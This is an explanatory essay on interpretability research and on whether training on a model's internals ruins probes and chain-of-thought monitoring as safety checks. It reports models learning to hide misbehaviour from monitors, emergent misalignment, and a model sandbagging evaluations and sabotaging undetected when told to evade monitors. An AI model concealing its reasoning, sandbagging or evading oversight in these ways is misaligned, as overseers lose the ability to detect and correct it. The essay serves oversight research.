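Some researchers now design tools for AI readers. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that existing data analysis tools hold AI agents back because their output, often charts, was designed for people. They study small statistical models fitted to tables of numbers, not the internals of language models, but they directly test whether legibility to AI differs from legibility to people.

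They measured legibility by giving a language model nothing but a text description of a statistical model and asking questions about it. For example, the description might be

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

and the question might be what the model predicts when x₀ = 2 and the other inputs are 0. The answer is 5.97. The team wrote 200 such tests and kept 157 of them aside. A coding agent then repeatedly rewrote a statistical model so that it would predict better and pass more of the other 43 tests. Its instructions told it to keep going without asking a human whether to continue.

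One of the resulting models predicted almost as well as the best opaque model and passed 71% of the held-out legibility tests, compared with 17% for the opaque model. Four data analysis agents scored between 8% and 73% higher on a separate benchmark when they were given a collection of these models. GPT-4o graded both the legibility tests and the final analyses, so the gain may partly reflect the kind of text GPT-4o tends to score highly. The result still shows that AI systems can use interpretability tools to do better work, and that other AI systems can build those tools.

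It does not show that people can keep a separate set of tools for themselves. Many of the new descriptions are still equations and rules that a trained person could read. Charts may be harder for some agents to read, but MAIA could already interpret images in 2024.

### Where to draw the line

If a tool's format offers little protection, people could restrict some other aspect of how AI systems use it. The cases above suggest three to consider.

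| Case | Who reads the output? | Who acts on it? | Does a model study itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's neuron study | People and GPT-4 | People | No |
| Natural language autoencoders | People | People | Yes, through copies |
| Barez's proposal | Experts and an agent | An agent, when an expert asks | Not necessarily |
| Agentic-imodels | AI agents | AI agents | No |
| Astra's repair of Qwen | Astra | Astra | No |

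A rule about who may read the output is the hardest to enforce, since language models can read plain English too. Making explanations more reliable could worsen the problem. An audit of OpenAI's neuron explanations found English too vague and suggested that a programming language might be a better medium. Code is easier to check, but it is also the form in which RicG expects an AI to improve its own reasoning.

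A rule against AIs studying themselves has more appeal. One reader of RicG's essay said that most people in alignment imagine a separate AI tool interpreting a model, rather than a model interpreting itself. But the reader also thought that developers would probably give an AGI such tools if the tools made it more capable. RicG saw little difference between the two cases, since a tool that helps people understand a network can also help the AI that runs on it understand it.

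Copies make the ban even harder to apply. A reader asked what would happen if an AI trained a "twin" on other hardware and studied that. Someone replied that the twin would have different weights and perhaps different goals, so the AI would learn less from it. RicG wanted the ban to cover every copy of the system. That would rule out natural language autoencoders, a useful safety tool that relies on copies of the model under study. It would still allow Astra's repair of Qwen, the most striking case of an AI improving a network, because Astra was working on somebody else's model.

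RicG also made an exception for narrow tools that help people with interpretability, and wished that OpenAI had used something narrower than GPT-4. A probe fits the exception well, since it can detect a concept but can't write code. But OpenAI's explanations improved with the general ability of the model that wrote them, so developers who insisted on narrow tools would probably have to accept worse ones.

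The most useful distinction seems to be whether people or AI systems act on the output. A company could let an AI system read activations and write explanations, but allow only people to approve changes to weights or training. This would keep the safety benefits of automation without letting AI improve itself without human involvement. The reader who had first asked RicG to withdraw the essay took a similar view. That reader thought the danger would come from leaving people out, and that OpenAI's study probably reduced it slightly by moving towards letting people check a system.

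RicG doubted that this would be enough, because the process might become too fast for people to follow. In Astra's case, the main obstacle was understanding the edit, rather than speed. A person could easily have paused a 20-hour session before the edit took effect, but could not have understood 131,072 altered weights by reading them. The reviewer would have had to rely on Astra's explanation and on tests of the edited model, and those tests might miss a change the AI had made for another purpose.

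AI agents that write training code also make it harder to distinguish people improving a model from AI improving itself. An agent might read an explanation of a model's fault and propose a change to the next training run, which an engineer approves along with dozens of others. The AI has then chosen the change, even though the engineer formally made the decision. The rule would work better if companies recorded which changes came from an AI's study of a model's internals and reviewed those more closely.

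### Whether interpretability has sped up AI research

METR has estimated how much Anthropic has accelerated, but because of the company's redactions, outsiders can't tell how much of the acceleration came from AI systems that write code, how much from better training methods and how much, if any, from interpretability.

The experiments whose methods are public don't show such a speed-up either. Astra's edit improved a small model, but the improved model did not help Astra make the next edit, so the result gives little evidence about RicG's k. Singh and colleagues measured the quality of data analyses and did not test whether an agent with their tools would build better language models. The comparison of interpretability agents with and without activation oracles comes closest to a direct test, and it showed no clear gain.

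Researchers could test RicG's fear by giving the same AI research agent the same training problem twice, once with access to a model's internals and once without, and then repeating the comparison with the resulting model. If access helped more in each round, people would have reason to restrict it well before an AI could rewrite itself completely.

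## Whether training on a model's internals spoils them as a safety check

Even if only people may act on an interpretability tool's findings, they still have to decide whether to use those findings in training. If a company's probe detects that a model is lying, the company can reject the model, or it can use the result in training so that the next version lies less. Many safety researchers think that training on a probe's results destroys its value for deciding whether to reject a model.

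Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 new models are deceptive, and that a probe flags 90% of the deceptive models and 5% of the honest ones. That leaves 10 deceptive models and 855 honest ones unflagged, so the chance that an unflagged model is deceptive is 10/865, or about 1.2%, down from 10% before the test. Now suppose developers train all 1,000 models against the probe, and none become more honest, but the probe now flags only 20% of the deceptive ones. That leaves 80 deceptive models and the same 855 honest ones unflagged, so passing the test lowers the chance that a model is deceptive only from 10% to 80/935, or about 8.6%.

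That example leaves out the possibility that training might make some of the models honest. But if it made half of them honest, 40 of the remaining 50 deceptive models would still pass the weakened test, four times as many as when developers kept the probe for testing. Training would have to make seven-eighths of the deceptive models honest to bring the number that pass down to the same level.

A developer who rejects a model has to build another and might keep trying until one passes. If the attempts are independent, a model that passes still has only a 1.2% chance of being deceptive. In practice they aren't fully independent, because engineers change something between attempts, partly in response to the probe. But choosing among a few finished models puts much less optimization pressure on the probe than adjusting the weights thousands of times during training to pass it.

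Nobody knows how far training on a model's internals would lower the probe's detection rate or how much deception it would remove, and disagreements about this training are mostly about those two quantities.

### Goodfire's intentional design

Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, wants engineers to see what each example is teaching the model and correct it during training. Goodfire calls this programme *intentional design*.

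His illustration is a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic, but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time. Goodfire separates the two lessons with a sparse autoencoder. If gₜ is the gradient at token t (how a small change in the activations there would change the training error), and a feature has direction d and strength fₜ, then the feature's score is the average over all tokens of

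fₜ (d · gₜ)

The scores show which features the text would affect. In the pirate example, those features included pirate speech, but also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So".

An engineer might want a model to learn arithmetic from examples written in pirate speech without learning to talk like a pirate. According to McGrath, deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the examples still favour pirate speech and the network learns another way to produce it. He concludes that engineers should change the training problem so that the unwanted lesson no longer helps the model, rather than fight gradient descent.

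McGrath and Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, discussed this principle in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Backprop is short for backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients. They gave the example of inoculation prompting, which doesn't use internals. If a model can cheat on a training task, developers tell it in the prompt that cheating is allowed. A model that then cheats is following its instructions, so training doesn't teach it to ignore instructions. Goodfire has other methods that it hasn't published, partly for commercial reasons and partly, McGrath said, because the company wants to be able to back out if the methods turn out to be dangerous.

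He also hopes a model could learn from one example what now takes 100. That would be a large gain in capability, so intentional design could cause harm by the first route even if it left every safety check intact.

McGrath suggests protecting the checks by training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Tools used in training have to use little compute, while auditors who examine a finished model once can use slower ones, such as activation oracles and interpretability agents. He admits that many tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, so a model that became unreadable with one tool might become unreadable with the others.

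### An experiment on invented facts

Goodfire's first demonstration concerned hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on questions that call for long factual answers. Checking those answers is expensive because a stronger model has to search the web for every claim. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check a set of answers, then trained probes to predict Gemini's labels from Gemma's activations.

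Suppose Gemma writes that a composer was born in Leipzig in 1791. The method then works as follows:

1. One probe marks the birthplace and date as claims that somebody could check, and a second estimates whether Gemma made them up.
2. If the second probe raises an alarm, Gemma has to choose between keeping the claim, withdrawing it and correcting it, and write a suitable reply.
3. Another probe scores the reply. The team trained separate probes for withdrawals and corrections, since a good withdrawal only has to admit the doubt, but a good correction has to supply the right fact.
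4. Reinforcement learning adjusts Gemma to earn higher scores. The reward also depends on whether the reply is readable and on topic.

The scoring probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma while that copy processes the trained model's reply. Probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, only 10 came from the trained model making up less in the first place. Another 13 came from correcting or withdrawing claims, and 35 came from leaving those corrections and withdrawals in the text as the model kept writing, which seems to have made it more careful. The original Gemma improved by roughly 30% with the same monitoring and its own corrections left in the text, so about half of the reduction needed no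 training on internals.

Prasad and colleagues checked several ways the improvement might have been false. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it had not simply started saying less. It did about as well as before on standard benchmarks, although its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by two points. In blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. The scoring probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's.

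That last check is encouraging, but the monitoring probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations when corrections stayed in the text, and 15% of their alarms were false. Gemini labelled the training data and also graded the final answers, so its mistakes could affect both. The team audited some of its verdicts by hand.

McGrath said he never saw training defeat the probe. If the team trained for too long, the model started to write nonsense first. He thought it implausible that the model had learned to fool both the probe and Gemini, a stronger model with access to the web. This argument is good when it concerns facts that Gemini can look up, but no web search can reveal whether a model has a hidden aim.

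The frozen copy also makes the experiment a weaker test of training on internals than it appears. The copy reads only what the trained model writes, so the reward doesn't depend on how the model produced the text. That probably helped preserve the probes, but it also means the method can't reward a model for doing the right thing for the right reasons unless those reasons show in the text.

### "The most forbidden technique"

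The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on its reasoning or on what an interpretability tool finds, because they need those to learn when it is misbehaving. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had warned that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Experiments have since shown that training a model against a monitor can teach it to conceal misbehaviour.

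Goodfire's critics doubted that analysing the gradient avoids the problem. One forum user argued that it could help only if engineers understood every part of the gradient, because otherwise the pressure would move into the parts they didn't understand. Another said the essay resembled a really clever design for a perpetual motion machine.

Other critics objected to the business more than to the research. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* is Nanda's defence of such work. One critic commented on it that the real complaint was that Goodfire planned to help leading AI companies train on internals for money. The critic couldn't see how else a company worth more than $1.2 billion would satisfy its investors. Nanda replied that he had spoken to Goodfire and was fairly sure this wasn't its main plan, since the customers it had announced wanted help with science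 or with sparse autoencoders. McGrath confirmed this. One participant was relieved, but wanted to see who the customers would be.

On The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath said that nobody should yet use these methods to train a frontier model (one of the most capable). He would first want evidence that auditors could find problems at least as well as they could without such training. Balsam said he would not currently recommend using them to make a model less deceptive. He added that Goodfire sells tools for monitoring deployed models, so ruining monitoring would damage one of its products. But the February essay called intentional design central to speeding up scalable alignment techniques, and said the company wanted its work to be relevant to the frontier.

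Nine months later, Goodfire got access to frontier training runs. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire and three other outside assessors on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training, for debugging and alignment. They will publish their findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

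Critics of training on a model's internals should generally welcome outside observers of a training run, because observing the run doesn't reward the model for what a probe reports. But engineers who learn that a worrying feature is growing may change the data until it disappears, which could make the tool that found it somewhat less reliable. A developer could measure this effect by checking the model with a second tool kept secret from the people who run the training.

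### Nanda's distinctions

Nanda sees no fundamental reason why training on internals should be forbidden when training on behaviour is acceptable, since all training optimises a model against some imperfect measure of what people want. Some goals may even be easier to specify with internals, such as getting a model to behave well for reasons other than knowing that somebody is watching.

A commenter answered that the difference is in what developers can still check. If they train on behaviour, they can still examine the model's written reasoning, and if they train on that too, they can still examine its internals. After they train on the internals, a clean result from checking them might mean only that they have become misleading. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many techniques, so a simple probe might fail while a more complex one, or an activation oracle, still works. He also thinks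 interpretability hasn't yet been shown to work as a test, and doesn't know of a lie detector he would trust.

Nanda thinks some uses of internals are more dangerous than others, though he stresses that his intuitions need testing. He worries less about a probe that stays frozen throughout training, because researchers can probably train a new one on the finished model. If developers instead retrain the probe regularly, say every 100 steps, they keep closing off the model's ways around it. Nanda expects this to make the method more effective, but also to push the model towards representing the concept in a form that no probe can read, which would leave developers unable to use probes as a safety check.

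Another distinction is how training uses the probe's score. Developers can let gradients flow through the probe, which specifies how to change the model's activations to lower the score. Or they can use the score only as a reward, which rates the output without specifying what to change inside the model. McGrath says the first approach fails, and Nanda is less worried about the second.

One critic suspected the opposite, that reinforcement learning would do more harm because the model might learn habits that evade many probes, whereas gradients would probably spoil only one. Nanda said he would rather do the research than guess. A participant noted that developers had long used reward models whose final step is essentially a probe, and that this did not seem to have seriously harmed interpretability.

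Nanda also asks whether the training task opposes the intervention. The probe has to withstand the full pressure of training if a model can earn its reward only by doing what the probe penalizes, but if an acceptable approach would work equally well, the probe only has to make that approach slightly more attractive. Goodfire's experiment was an easy case because nothing in it rewarded hallucination. Ordinary training may reward it, since people may prefer a confident answer without checking whether it is true. McGrath agreed that it would be very interesting to repeat the experiment under those conditions.

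Nanda also thinks the risk depends on what the training targets. He sees little danger in using internals to make a model write tidier code or adapt to a user's culture. If the model learns to hide untidy code from a probe, people can still read the code. Training against deception is riskier because it could damage the tools people would use to detect it. The argument for keeping internals as a held-out check is therefore strongest for deception, which is also what safety researchers would most like to train against.

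### Removing a concept during training

Nanda's best evidence about easy and hard cases comes from *concept ablation fine-tuning*, a method that Helena Casademunt, Caden Juang and colleagues, including Nanda, introduced in 2025. They tested it mainly on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, even though its training data contains no such answers.

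The method has four steps:

1. Researchers train a model on the code in the ordinary way and find the main directions in which its activations have changed. They can also use features from a sparse autoencoder.
2. They read the texts that activate each direction most strongly and pick out the directions that stand for unwanted concepts, such as violence or crime.
3. They go back to the original model and train it on the same code again, but this time they remove those directions from its activations at every step. For a single direction v of length 1, they replace the activation h with h − (h · v)v, which leaves nothing of h along v.
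4. They stop removing anything once training is over, and test the model as usual.

In step 3 the model can't use the unwanted concepts to get better at its task, so training doesn't reward strengthening them. The researchers reported that the model gave about a tenth as many misaligned answers as it did after ordinary training, and that it still learned to write the insecure code. The method also helped in two multiple-choice tasks where a misleading cue always agreed with the right answer during training. None of this required new training data.

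Concept ablation works because it blocks one way of fitting the data and leaves another available. A model can write insecure code without any general malice, whereas the pirate texts reward pirate speech directly. This difference explains the apparent conflict with Goodfire's warning about deleting the pirate direction. Developers should expect the trouble Goodfire warned about if they try to remove deception while training a model on a task that only deception can solve.

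The technique doesn't reward the model for keeping a probe's score low, so training has no score to exploit. But it makes the removed directions less useful for later audits. If auditors find no malice along those directions, the model might still represent it somewhere else. They would have more reason to trust tests of the model's behaviour, as in the original experiment, or checks along directions that nobody had used in training.

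### A system with separate beliefs and desires

In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the human brain for ideas about safe AI, agrees that training language models on their internals is almost certainly a very bad idea unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect any bad thought. But he thinks the human brain does something similar without such an obvious failure.

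People can feel bad because they *believe* a distant friend is suffering, even when they see and hear nothing. Byrnes infers that the brain's built-in reward system can read something in a person's learned picture of the world. He explains why this doesn't ruin the picture with a simplified model, in which the brain keeps beliefs and desires apart and updates them in different ways. If b stands for a person's thoughts about a plan, then desire is a weighted sum:

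value of the plan = w · b

In a person, learning to predict the world changes beliefs, while rewards change a separate set of weights. The reward system takes these beliefs as input but can't directly change them, so a painful belief that someone needs help makes the person want to help and doesn't make the belief go away. In an ordinary language model, the same weights store both what the model has learned about the world and what it has learned from rewards, and training on a reward can change any of them.

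A few days after the post appeared, Byrnes added that the separation protects less than he had said. The reward wouldn't create a form of deception that escapes the probe, but if the system happened to try one, it would earn more reward and repeat it. The system might also develop such deception in small steps, each a little harder for the probe to detect. Similarly, someone who feels bad about a friend's suffering can relieve that feeling either by helping or by no longer answering the friend's calls.

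One reader suggested separating desires from beliefs in AI systems with *gradient routing*, which applies an update only to chosen parts of a network. Interpretability rewards could then change the parts responsible for desires without changing beliefs. But the reader didn't know whether today's networks have such parts, or whether developers could create them without making the model worse.

Another reader proposed leaving the weights unchanged and having an automated process improve the model's written instructions instead. People would read the final instructions to find out what the model had learned. As long as nobody penalised instructions for looking bad, the process would not favour disguised ones. This should work for lessons that can be stated in plain English, but not for skills that nobody can write down.

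### Adoption before testing

Even if Nanda's distinctions are right, companies may not wait for researchers to confirm them. A commenter on his essay expected developers to use any method that helped with capabilities or deployment unless someone had already shown that it taught models to conceal things, and thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. If a method appeared to stop models from cheating on their training tasks, and no independent detector could test whether it had only hidden the cheating, the commenter expected companies to assume that the cheating had stopped.

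Nanda said outsiders could easily do the necessary research even if Goodfire never checked its own methods, and that he would probably give the project to a junior researcher. But he thought that, besides evidence of concealment, critics would need to show that the training had failed to improve behaviour or that the tool it broke had been useful. That standard is reasonable for deciding what to research, but too demanding for a company about to release a model, because an unproven tool may be the only one that would have found a problem.

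The two sides also disagreed about how soon this could happen. Nanda thought companies would train on internals only for major gains, because the complex systems that train frontier models would make it so inconvenient. A critic estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days at most. Nanda conceded that this method would be less trouble than he had suggested, but he still expected companies to resist the extra complexity. He also considers this method less dangerous than the others, so inconvenience might at least discourage companies from using the more dangerous ones.

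### Reading without changing

The argument for keeping interpretability as a held-out check conflicts with one of Kross's rules for choosing safer work. Kross considers interpretability dangerous when it shows a system's thoughts more clearly but provides no reliable way to change them. Under the held-out argument, reading a model's thoughts without changing them is the safe use, because the readings stay trustworthy.

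They disagree because Kross fears insights that make models more capable without giving people more control, while defenders of the held-out check fear that people will lose their evidence about whether they have control. A company can meet both concerns by acting on a probe's warnings without training on the probe. For example, it can retrain the model without the examples that taught it to deceive, then test the result with the same probe.

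Steering can sometimes satisfy both sides. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, they changed its activations only during the test. They used the kind of control Kross wants to get better evidence, without training the model. If developers instead trained a model to have no activity along the test-awareness direction, they might lose their best means of finding out how it behaves when it thinks it isn't being tested.

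### OpenAI and the chain of thought

Companies already face this choice with a model's chain of thought, which is text rather than part of the internals. Developers can either read it for signs of trouble or reward the model for what it contains. OpenAI considers grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning one of the clearest risks to *monitorability*, or how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may leave out its bad intentions.

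OpenAI accidentally broke its own rule against grading the chain of thought during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how the AI graders that help set rewards could see the chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood mostly agreed with its analysis. The accident shows that companies with a policy of keeping a check out of training also have to verify that their training systems follow it.

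OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, calls preserving the monitorability of the chain of thought a core research goal. The company monitors the full records of Astra's internal use, including its reasoning. But Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

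These results make some of OpenAI's good news harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra may well behave better, as other tests in the overview suggest. But if the flags depend partly on what a model writes in its reasoning, a monitor that caught half as much misbehaviour would produce the same drop even if behaviour hadn't changed. OpenAI says its concerns come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, so monitoring may have weakened much less in everyday use.

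OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. A model's internals are an obvious candidate. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company already uses activation probes as the first layer of its monitoring, ahead of models that read the reasoning and agents that investigate whole transcripts. As the chain of thought becomes less reliable, OpenAI would lose more by training against those probes.

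OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was measuring monitorability during training as well as before deployment. Developers could test their probes in the same way, by planting known faults in copies of a model before and after a new kind of training and comparing how many faults the probes find each time.
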